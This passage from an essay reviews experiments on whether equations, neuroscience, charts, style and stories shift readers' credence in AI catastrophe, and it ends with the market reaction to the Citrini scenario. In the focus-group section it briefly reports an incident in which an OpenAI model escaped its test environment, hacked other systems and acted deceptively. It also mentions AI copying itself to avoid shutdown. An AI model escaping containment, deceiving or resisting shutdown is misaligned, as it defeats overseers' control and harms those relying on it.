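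This defence fits the earlier calculation, in which notation slightly raised the probability that an argument was sound. But the scientists in Eriksson's study, who should know best whether mathematics is a sign of careful work, did not rate research more highly for including it.

Besides containing an equation, the added sentence also made the abstract longer, implied an extra result and used the word "model", which a third commenter called the most magical word in science. Some of the 4.7 points may therefore have nothing to do with mathematics. Eriksson could have separated the equation's effect from these other influences by giving some participants the same sentence without the equation.

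An essay about extinction gives readers more information to judge by than an abstract does. They can check whether the author ever uses the equation, and may notice if the author doesn't. They can also skip the equation, as many people do.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues found a similar effect using remarks about the brain. They asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings such as the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. Good explanations gave a reason, for example that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view, while bad ones just restated the finding. Some versions also said that brain scans had linked the curse to circuits in the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the explanation.

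Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) report in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* that Weisberg's team tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding a remark about the brain made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students, so taking a neuroscience class was not enough to prevent the effect. The remark did not change how satisfying the experts found bad explanations, but it made them like good ones less.

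Length is one possible cause, because the brain remark made each explanation longer. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested this with 322 people. Length and mentions of neuroscience each had a separate effect in making explanations more satisfying.

Later results have been less clear. Between 2008 and 2022, a lecturer at the University of Göttingen had 887 biology and biochemistry students each rate one explanation of the curse of knowledge, on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding the irrelevant brain remark lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28, but raised that of the bad one only from −0.04 to 0.07. The results varied a lot from year to year, though, and the students saw only one of Weisberg's 18 topics.

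Väth and colleagues then ran an online study with all 18 topics. They had hoped for 1,000 participants but analysed answers from 430, who ranged from people without a high-school diploma to professors of neuroscience. The remark about the brain raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, as in the original study and consistent with Eriksson's division between scientists and everyone else. People preferred good explanations to bad ones only slightly, with or without neuroscience, which surprised the researchers.

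A meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants found that including neuroscience in an explanation had a mild but clear effect on how laypeople judged it. The effect was stronger when people rated how satisfying the explanation was, or how well they thought they understood it, than when they rated how convincing it was or gave a verdict as mock jurors. Pictures of the brain seem to have even less effect than words. In ten new versions of a well-known experiment, adding a brain image to an article had little or no influence on whether people agreed with the article.

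Readers' existing beliefs also matter. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, gave people a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Participants thought the same study was sound when its result suited their beliefs and criticised it when it didn't. If readers treat theorems in the same way, a formal argument about AI might please people who already fear AI and irritate people who don't, without much changing what either group believes. Nobody seems to have tested this.

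### Charts and a chemical formula

In a study published in 2014, Aner Tal and Brian Wansink told people that a new drug had reduced the share of patients who caught a cold from 87% to 47%. Some participants also saw a bar chart of the same two numbers. Of those who saw only the text, 21 out of 31 believed that the drug reduced illness, compared with 28 out of 29 of those who also saw the chart. Medical Xpress (2014) reports that in another of their experiments, with 57 people, participants who saw the chemical formula of the active ingredient expected the drug to work for 5.9 hours, compared with 3.8 hours among those who read a description in words.

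Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts*, suspected that the chart might have legitimately persuaded people by making the size of the improvement easier to grasp. They ran four replications with the original wording and 623 people in total, and added a question about how many of 20 people due to catch a cold would still catch it after taking the drug.

The four replications did not reproduce the persuasive effect. In the first, 90% of people believed the drug worked without the chart and 87% with it. In the fourth, which recruited Americans from the same website as Tal and Wansink's first experiment, people who saw the chart were less convinced than those who didn't. Across all four, Dragicevic and Jansen concluded that the chart probably helped people understand the numbers slightly better and very likely made them less convinced that the drug worked.

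Much of the disagreement between Tal and Wansink's results and Dragicevic and Jansen's replication comes from participants who saw no chart. On average, they rated their belief in the drug at 4.7 out of 9 in Tal and Wansink's second experiment and 6.5 in the replication, after reading the same text. Dragicevic and Jansen could not explain the difference. Tal and Wansink's chart may have looked powerful because their text-only readers were unusually sceptical.

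The replication did not retest the chemical formula. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists it as the only attempt to repeat any part of Tal and Wansink's study, so the evidence for the extra two hours still comes from 57 people. Journals have retracted several of Wansink's other papers over problems such as unreliable data, although Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions* noted that this one had not been retracted.

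Dragicevic and Jansen's suspicion also applies to equations. An equation is meant to show readers how a conclusion depends on its assumptions, and it can persuade them by doing so. A researcher who wants to show that mathematics merely impresses people therefore needs to check that it didn't also inform them. Eriksson avoided this problem by choosing an equation that had nothing to do with the subject. That made the result easier to interpret, but it also made the experiment less like real writing about catastrophe, in which even a poor formula usually has some connection to the argument.

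### The same facts in two styles

Of these experiments, the one in *(Un-)scientifically Spun* (Banerjee and Momsen, 2025) comes closest to comparing two ways of writing a warning. In it, 2,346 people in the United States rated how harmful current levels of carbon dioxide are, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading one paragraph. The paragraph described the gas as harmful, described it as beneficial, or reached no conclusion. ChatGPT wrote each paragraph in both a scientific and an unscientific style, with the same facts in the same order. For example, where the scientific version calls carbon dioxide necessary for photosynthesis, the unscientific one begins, "CO2 is like plant food, ya know?"

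The table gives the average change in how harmful people thought the gas was. The last column gives the probability of a difference between the styles at least as large as the one observed if style had no effect.

| Message of the paragraph | Scientific style | Unscientific style | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide does harm | +5.3 | +6.6 | 0.27 |
| Carbon dioxide does good | −16.5 | −20.5 | 0.06 |
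| No conclusion | +0.9 | +0.2 | 0.43 |

Content mattered far more than style. The harmful and beneficial messages moved people in opposite directions and left them about 24 points apart, while the largest difference between styles was four points.

Banerjee and Momsen offer weak evidence for their conclusion that the unscientific style changes beliefs more, especially when the message agrees with what the reader already thinks. They split each message's readers into those who were more and less concerned at the start, which gives six comparisons between styles. Only one has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. If style made no difference, there would still be about a 26% chance of at least one such result.

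The experiment is better evidence against the idea that a scientific style is strongly persuasive. For the paragraph about harm, the results are consistent with anything from about one point more concern with the scientific style to between three and four points more with the chatty one. A scientific style is therefore unlikely to add as much as ten points of concern.

Before the main experiment, Banerjee and Momsen asked other people to rate the paragraphs. These raters found the scientific versions more credible than the unscientific ones, although the facts were the same. In the main experiment, however, the scientific versions did not change beliefs more than the unscientific ones.

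At the end, participants could do a tedious number-finding task to raise money for carbon offsets. Neither the message nor the style clearly affected how much of the task they did.

This study did not test fiction, since its unscientific paragraphs had no characters or plot, only slang and comparisons such as a "cozy blanket for the planet". The question was also about how harmful something is, which is close to credence but not the same as the probability of a disaster. People in the United States have heard about carbon dioxide for decades, so style might matter more for a danger that was new to them.

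### Trust in scientists and the guru effect

Who seems to have written a text can matter more than how technical it looks. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues (2022) showed 10,195 people in 24 countries obscure, meaningless statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. In every country, people found the statements more credible when they were attributed to the scientist. The experiment included no unattributed statements, so it shows that people trust scientists more than gurus, but not how much a scientist's name adds to a statement's credibility.

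Eriksson suggests that people may tend to be impressed by what they don't understand, and points to what the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber called the guru effect. In his 2010 essay of that name, Sperber starts from listeners' ordinary assumption that a speaker has something worth saying. They soon drop it when a stranger talks gibberish, but when a respected thinker does so, they conclude that the meaning must be too deep for them, and the obscurity counts in the thinker's favour. Admirers who have spent years on a difficult text also have reason to tell others that it was worth the effort, which brings in new readers who trust the author before they begin.

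The guru effect could explain why Eriksson's equation impressed people who couldn't read it but not scientists. Participants didn't know who had written the abstracts, though, so any trust they had must have been in academic research or in mathematics itself. The effect fits the neuroscience results less well, because Sperber's readers admire a text they know they haven't understood, whereas irrelevant neuroscience tends to make people feel they have understood more. The effect also depends on obscurity, and the scientific paragraphs in Banerjee and Momsen's study weren't especially obscure, since people in a preliminary test followed them about as well as the chatty ones.

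An experimenter could test the guru effect by giving readers a clear or an obscure version of the same argument, under the name of either a famous researcher or an unknown one. If Sperber is right, obscurity should help the famous author and hurt the unknown one. Until someone does this, the guru effect is only one of several possible explanations. A more charitable one is that readers sensibly expect mathematics to come with careful work.

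### Referees and citations

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* gives only an anecdote as evidence that equations help a paper get past reviewers. Data are now available from *What Drives Paper Acceptance* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025), which analysed more than 28,000 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Among 8,624 papers from 2025, those with more equations and tables tended to get higher scores for their contribution.

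This might mean that equations impress reviewers, or equally that people with more to contribute write more equations. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations, yet they advise authors whose papers have low scores to write concisely "with tables/equations". That advice makes sense only if the equations themselves raise the score, which the study can't show.

Biologists seem to react in the opposite way. Tim Fawcett and Andrew Higginson (2012) counted the equations in papers on ecology and evolution, and found that each additional equation per page of the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations. Scientific American's *Scientists They're Just Like Us!* pointed out that this pattern could slow science if theorists and experimenters stop reading each other's work.

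Citations can't show whether biologists disbelieved the mathematics or just found it hard. Suppose 100 biologists open each of two papers. Sixty finish the plain one and half of them are convinced enough to cite it, which gives 30 citations. Only 20 finish the one full of equations, but 15 of them are convinced enough to cite it. The mathematical paper gets half as many citations, although it persuaded a larger share of the people who finished it. Citation counts also include people who cite a paper to attack it.

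Two details of the study make difficulty a more likely explanation than distrust. The drop in citations came from non-theoretical papers, whose authors are probably less comfortable with equations. Equations in an appendix did not reduce citations, and a biologist who distrusted mathematical models would presumably distrust them there too. However, papers with equations in an appendix may differ in other ways, such as having a simpler main idea.

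Physics World reports that Fawcett has given physicists similar advice, recommending that they explain their equations in more words and move intermediate steps to an appendix. In the same article, the physicist Jonathan Kollmer objects that purely correlational studies "give no insight about any causal relationship". His objection also applies to the finding about machine-learning reviewers. The two results don't contradict each other, since a referee has agreed to read the whole paper, while a biologist looking for something to cite can stop at the first page of algebra. Members of the public reading a warning about a catastrophe are even freer to stop.

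### Probabilities in words and in numbers

The dispute over p(doom) is partly about whether a figure makes a risk seem more serious or better understood than it is. Intelligence analysts often describe risks with words such as "unlikely", partly from a related fear that percentages would make officials overconfident. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) tested this concern in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, using survey experiments to compare how national security professionals reacted to numerical and verbal assessments for the same kind of decision.

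Receiving percentages made participants less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. This counts against the fear that officials will treat any number as settled fact. But the experiments didn't measure whether participants thought the assessments were well founded. The effect on caution may also be harder to predict for AI. A cautious official might delay a military operation after reading that it has a 60% chance of success. Nobody knows whether the same official would become more or less willing to restrict AI after reading that it has a 5% chance of killing everyone, because people disagree about whether it is riskier to restrict AI or to leave it unrestricted.

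Numbers had a worse effect on the people who produced them than on readers. Participants who had to estimate probabilities in figures were more overconfident than those who used words, and the worst forecasters were affected most. Someone who turns a vague unease about AI into a percentage may therefore be misled by it more than readers are.

Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues found in *Show Me the Numbers* (2014) that people take a precise figure as a sign that its author is confident. This is sensible in daily life, because someone who says that a train leaves at 4:17 has probably looked it up. It works badly when estimates are multiplied, because the arithmetic adds precision that nobody intended. The six round credences in Carlsmith's report multiply to 5.1376%. That figure is calculated correctly, but if it were printed, readers could easily think that the author knew the risk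 to four decimal places. Rounding it to "about 5%" removes the false signal without hiding anything.

### Which readers and which judgements

Technical material most easily impresses people who can't judge it, and they usually rate the writing or the research a little more highly as a result. The typical gain is about as large as Eriksson's 4.7 points. When researchers have asked what people believe about the subject itself, technical form has made little difference or has failed to help when the study was repeated. The chemical formula did make a difference, but nobody has checked that result.

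This makes it doubtful that formal papers about AI owe much of their influence to meaningless mathematics. Their main readers are computer scientists and mathematicians, the group in which Eriksson found no gain. These readers may still trust a theorem too much because they overlook a bridging assumption, but that is a different mistake, and none of these experiments tested for it. Policymakers and journalists are more like Eriksson's other participants, and may judge the research to be good without changing their minds about the danger.

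## How readers of writing on AI risk respond

The nonsense math effect did not appear among people with scientific degrees, but such readers still have strong tastes in writing about AI risk. In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns had about 28 machine-learning researchers rate eight short introductions to the subject. The researchers, who had all recently published at leading conferences, scored each introduction from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

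Blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, did best on all three ratings. A talk by Carlsmith on power-seeking AI came last overall, just below an essay by Ajeya Cotra. The raters tended to prefer technical pieces written by machine-learning researchers for their colleagues. They disliked philosophical approaches, complained about speculation and wanted empirical evidence.

The pieces differed in too many other ways for this result to be attributed to style. Steinhardt was a colleague writing in the raters' own vocabulary, whereas Carlsmith was a philosopher. To isolate the effect of style, Gates and Burns would have had to show some raters Carlsmith's argument under Steinhardt's name, and to add a second group of raters from outside the field. The conclusions also differed. Steinhardt's posts make no explicit claim about extinction, while Carlsmith's talk is almost entirely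 about it, so a researcher who thought extinction far-fetched would naturally agree more with Steinhardt. Gates and Burns also didn't ask whether any of the pieces had changed the raters' minds, and a rater could have given Steinhardt's posts a 7 without being influenced by them.

### What researchers know and accept

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts, mostly academics, which ideas about AI safety they knew and which claims they accepted. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Some must have agreed with both, which is consistent if they think the danger is real but smaller than people generally claim. Thirty-five percent thought that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly.

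Many respondents didn't know the vocabulary of the debate. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and only 21% said they knew it fairly well or better. Yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means. So asking whether people recognise a term is a poor way to find out whether they accept the idea.

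Experts who knew the term were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they haven't read the arguments. The correlation could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in which Field took part, and they were likely to both know the terms and worry about AI. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied.

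The survey also included a small experiment. Each participant read one of four texts, assigned at random:

- an excerpt from the AI researcher Stuart Russell explaining the danger
- a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mainly about other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional scenario of the near future
- a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction

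Participants rated their agreement with the same nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. Only 87 people got past the reading, or roughly 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed an effect as large as the average one for stories in Braddock and Dillard's review. The four texts also made different arguments. Participants found Russell's the most convincing, but that could be because of his standing, his reasoning or his sober tone. At least one expert objected to the form of a reading, dismissing it as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

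### Probabilities before and after

Field asked people whether they agreed with statements and did not ask for probabilities. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the audience gave their p(doom) before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, moderated. Soares talked for about 13 minutes, Kestin raised objections and asked questions for 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

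About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. They chose from seven bands of probability for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Kestin and Soares use the midpoints of these bands to describe a rise from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look bigger than it was. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same band both times. A median can move a whole band when a few people near the middle change their answers.

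| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

The 70% figure is almost no evidence of what the public believes, or even of what the book's readers believe. People who spend an evening on a book with that title are unusual, and this audience already put the risk at about 50% when it arrived. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers answering a similar question gave a median of 5%. Self-selection distorts the estimate of the change less, because the same people answered twice. But people who chose to come may also have been easier to persuade than people picked at random.

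Without a control group, it is unclear whether some estimates would have drifted over the hour anyway. Some attendees may also have raised their answers to please the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and if unimpressed attendees were more likely to leave early or ignore the second one, the average change is too high.

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which compares the 29 upward and 6 downward moves with what fair coin tosses would produce. The ratio makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't give the odds that the talk was the cause. The talk probably did cause much of the rise, since newcomers moved the most and had the most to learn. That pattern is slightly uncertain because the survey asked about prior familiarity only at the end, when people shaken by the argument might feel they had known very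 little. The audience heard a talk and a debate, so the result can't show whether the book's parables persuade anyone.

Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks, tested ordinary media coverage on a broader sample. *Paper Summary*, a 2023 post, describes the study as ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading an article or watching a video about the danger of AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

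For a second measure, participants listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction. Depending on the article or video, between 26% and 64% of them placed AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. The list mostly tests what comes to mind, and someone who has just watched a video about AI will remember to include it. These percentages therefore don't show how many people came to think extinction by AI more probable. In the same research group's surveys, over 90% of people didn't mention AI, robots or anything similar when first asked for three possible causes of extinction. Yet when asked about AI specifically, the average participant in this study gave it more than a one in eight chance of ending humanity.

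Videos raised the probability estimates about 4.8 percentage points more than articles did. This is one of the few comparisons of form in research on AI catastrophe, but the videos and articles also differed in content. One video showed Elon Musk giving a "last warning" and another was a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fears, while the articles came from Vox, Salon and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. One of the *Trouw* headlines is about the government's digital agenda and doesn't mention extinction. Viewers may have responded to a famous face, a more alarming message or moving pictures. None of the items named was fiction or a formal argument, and the study had no control group.

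Reading an argument doesn't always raise a reader's estimate of the risk. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 570 people gave their p(doom) before and after reading one of eleven short texts, one of which was a control. In the first of its four polls, participants were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them. That poll printed counterarguments next to the arguments, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose, but only by 1.3% on average. Kestin also raised counterarguments at Harvard, but estimates there still rose. The difference might come from the hour of discussion, the speaker or the kind of people who attend such talks.

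Asking people afterwards whether their concern has changed can produce more impressive figures. Wilson had people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence based on Cotra's analogy about a young businessperson, and 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophe. The analogy seemed to work on this audience, although the machine-learning researchers had ranked an essay by Cotra near the bottom. The two results don't conflict, since one group reported its concern and the other rated a text. But people who have just read a warning can guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and "much more concerned" could mean that their estimate of the risk rose from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 50%.

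### Studies with a control group

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiments on this kind of writing, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. They showed people five headlines with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

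The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms didn't consistently fall. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests. In the third study, which was larger, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than catastrophe.

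Hoes and Gilardi noticed that their main question, how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" something, combined two different matters. A reader might think that an AI could design a deadly virus but that nobody would let it. In the later studies they therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years, but the effect on catastrophe that held up best was the one on capability.

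Their result is reasonable evidence that individual readers can worry about two things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it doesn't settle whether talk of extinction diverts governments' attention or research funding, which depend on institutions rather than survey answers. Greater concern also doesn't necessarily lead to action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have failed to mobilise the public for long.

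Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite all the headlines in their experiments in the style of the *New York Times*, so that any difference between the groups would come from the content rather than the form. A test of form would have to keep the content fixed and vary the style.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an experiment on tone that Johanna ran for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. Each article explained that powerful AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One discussed only the dangers, another highlighted promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

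The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, although readers judged it less credible than the other articles. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. Estimates of the likelihood of an existential catastrophe within five and ten years showed the same pattern.

However, the hopeful article may have produced lower estimates because of its content rather than its tone, since learning that people are making progress on a problem is a good reason to think it less dangerous. A commenter also asked whether some other feature of the articles could explain the results, since each tone had only one article. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The effects on policy views followed a different pattern. Support for a federal regulator was higher after any of the articles than in the control group,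 with no significant difference among the three, but the frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

Very few experiments have combined a fictional AI scenario with a question about probability. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot in which 42 people from a chat channel for LessWrong, a forum where much writing on AI risk appears, estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first considered an imaginary crisis in which they had to decide whether to authorise a military strike. Their estimates differed from the other group's (p = 0.04) and were apparently higher, so a frightening scenario may make a good outcome seem more likely if readers think fear will lead governments to negotiate. With only around 21 people in each group, the result might not replicate.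 The scenario group also had to make a decision, which most readers of a scenario do not.

### Long argument and real incidents

Most of these people spent minutes on the subject, but the 22 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* spent eight weeks on it. Eleven were worried about AI, and eleven, most of them superforecasters, were sceptical. They read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

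The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each median moved by a fifth, and the worried group's was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle to agreement.

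The organisers had picked these people because they disagreed strongly, so they were harder to persuade than a typical reader. At Harvard, newcomers changed their estimates most, and those who already knew the subject well changed theirs little. Someone who has heard an argument many times learns nothing from hearing it again, and this alone could explain much of why an hour's talk shifted estimates while two months of debate hardly did.

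The groups also disagreed about theoretical arguments with several steps. The worried participants gave them more weight, while the sceptics doubted that they are much use in forecasting. One commenter thought the worried group had to rely on such arguments, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why history is a poor guide. Another replied that this doesn't make the arguments any better, because long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong. The conjunction rule supports this reply when every step is necessary. However, the worried participants began their summary by saying that survival requires many things to go right, which applies the rule to survival instead of catastrophe.

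The sceptics said they would take the theory more seriously if METR or a similar organisation found that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A consultancy's focus groups suggest that other people also respond to demonstrations. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of groups in July and August 2026. The first script told participants to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

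The second script replaced the warnings with a short account of a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that catastrophe had seemed like conjecture in the first round but now seemed plausible.

Unlike an invented story, this one is evidence, but the focus groups can't show how much of the effect came from the facts and how much from the storytelling. Separating the two would have required giving some participants the same facts as a dry incident report. Other parts of the script had also changed. It now openly acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up *2001*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. In the first round, participants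 had supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, so a campaigner who wants those rules may not need to change how likely anyone thinks a catastrophe is.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have presented the same argument for an AI catastrophe as a story, as plain prose and as a formal argument, and asked readers of each version how likely the catastrophe is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes that how describing AI in human terms affects people's fears also needs further study. Ward and colleagues compared single-victim stories with statistics, but measured only concern.

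A basic version of the experiment would randomly assign readers to one of four texts of the same length, with no author's name.

| Text | Contents | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | The premises, the evidence and the conclusion | The baseline for form |
| Story | The same premises and evidence, with characters and a plot | Whether narrative changes credence |
| Formal argument | The same premises and evidence, numbered, with notation and a derivation | Whether mathematics changes credence |
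| Unrelated article | Nothing about AI | Whether the argument has any effect in any form |

The hardest part is keeping the content equal, because a story needs names, places and events, and each of these adds information or seems to. The researchers could list every premise and fact, then have people who don't know the study's purpose check that each version contains them all and no further evidence. A fifth text, a dated list of the story's events without characters or scenes, would help separate the effect of added detail from the effect of narrative. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared their system with an expert's story on the same topic partly so that participants in both groups, not just one, could guess what the researchers hoped for. The three versions of the argument would provide the same protection here.

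Each version should also come in a sound form and a flawed one, in which a bridging assumption is missing or an irrelevant reason replaces a good one. Suppose the flaw lowers readers' credence by ten points in the plain version but by only two in the story. The story would then be making the flaw harder to notice, which is the main worry about stories. If credence fell by fifteen points in the formal version, the notation would be making the mistake easier to find. Without the flawed texts, a rise in credence would be hard to judge, because readers of a clear story might simply have understood a good argument better.

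Readers should estimate the chance of a catastrophe before they rate the text's quality and credibility, so that the ratings don't influence the estimate. They should estimate both the chance of a catastrophe by any route and the chance of one by the particular route in the text. A reader who rates the particular route as more likely has broken the conjunction rule, and researchers could check whether the story leads more readers to make this error.

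Half of each group should answer in percentages and half as one chance in some number, to test the effect of the answer format. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered in percentages, and about 750,000 times lower when they answered as one chance in some number. If the format can matter that much, a difference of a few percentage points between readers of a story and readers of a theorem means little.

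A single story might also fail just because it is bad, so several writers should each produce a full set of texts, on more than one argument. A second survey some weeks later would show whether any change lasts.

Shen, Sheer and Li's review of health messages found that stories had an advantage of about 0.13 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small between two versions, researchers would need about 930 readers of each. A study with a sound and a flawed version of each of the three forms, plus the unrelated article, would have seven groups and need about 6,500 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Testing whether the flaw matters more in one form than another would take several times as many people, unless the difference was large. Asking people for their credence before they read, as well as after, would make the estimates more precise, but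 it might lead them to repeat their first answer.

Experts would be much harder to recruit. At the response rate Field got, recruiting 930 machine-learning researchers for each version would mean writing to more than 9,000 people each time, so a study of experts could realistically detect only large effects.

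## Cases in which a scenario reached a wide public

Without an experiment that directly compares fiction and mathematics, people who argue about them tend to cite famous cases. A case can show how people responded to a text they chose to read. But it has no control group, and another event in the same week could usually explain the reaction.

### The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis

On 22 February 2026, a small investment research firm called Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay written with Alap Shah. It is written as a memo to investors dated June 2028. In the scenario, AI programs have replaced a large share of office workers, who have stopped spending, and the damage has spread through the financial system. Unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak. The catastrophe is economic rather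 than existential, since nobody dies.

The memo's imagined narrator notes that the latest unemployment figure was 0.3 points worse than expected. No forecaster could know that two years ahead, and the argument doesn't depend on it, but the detail makes the memo resemble the market reports that investors read every month.

OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reprints the introduction, in which the authors call the piece "a scenario, not a prediction" and say its only purpose is to model a possibility that few people had explored. They hoped it would prepare readers for "left tail risks", which are very bad outcomes with a low probability.

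On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 821 points, or 1.7%. In *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, the newsletter writer Linas attributes the Dow's entire fall to the essay. Linas also reports that 16 million people read the essay on X. According to Linas, Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, shared it with the comment "And you think I'm bearish."

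An Associated Press report carried by PBS (2026) put tariffs first in its account of the fall. The Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's import taxes on Friday. Trump announced a 10% replacement that day and raised it to 15% on Saturday. Monday was the first trading day after both the tariff increase and the essay, so the fall in the index alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

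A third piece of news came on Monday itself, when Anthropic announced that its programming tool could do much of the work of modernising software written in COBOL, an old language that many large organisations still depend on. IBM earns a lot from such work, and TheStreet Pro attributes the fall of nearly 12% in its shares to the announcement, but Linas counts the fall among the essay's effects. Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026) puts it at 13% and says that IBM pulled the Dow down. As a rough guide, if the Dow weighted its 30 companies equally rather than by share price, a 13% drop in one of them would lower the index by 0.43%, a quarter of the day's loss.

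DoorDash's 6.6% fall is better evidence of the essay's influence, because the essay had singled out delivery platforms as victims of AI, and a tax on imports is not an obvious reason to sell shares in a food delivery company. But for weeks investors had been selling shares in companies they thought AI would hurt. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, reported that the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on 12 February, when similar fears were circulating. That drop was bigger than the one after the essay, and it came ten days before the essay was published. A fairer test would compare the companies that Citrini named with similar companies that it didn't.

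Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests, with justified caution, that the dip may have been the first AI sell-off caused partly by self-published fiction.

Even if the essay caused the entire fall, that would imply only a modest change in how likely investors thought the scenario was. Suppose they price shares at the average of the possible outcomes and expect the S&P 500 to lose 38% if the scenario comes true. To lower the index by 1%, the essay would have to raise the scenario's probability by about 2.6 percentage points (1/38). It might even lower the index without raising that probability, because a trader who thinks the story is nonsense will still sell if other people seem likely to panic. Share prices are therefore a poor measure of what investors believed.

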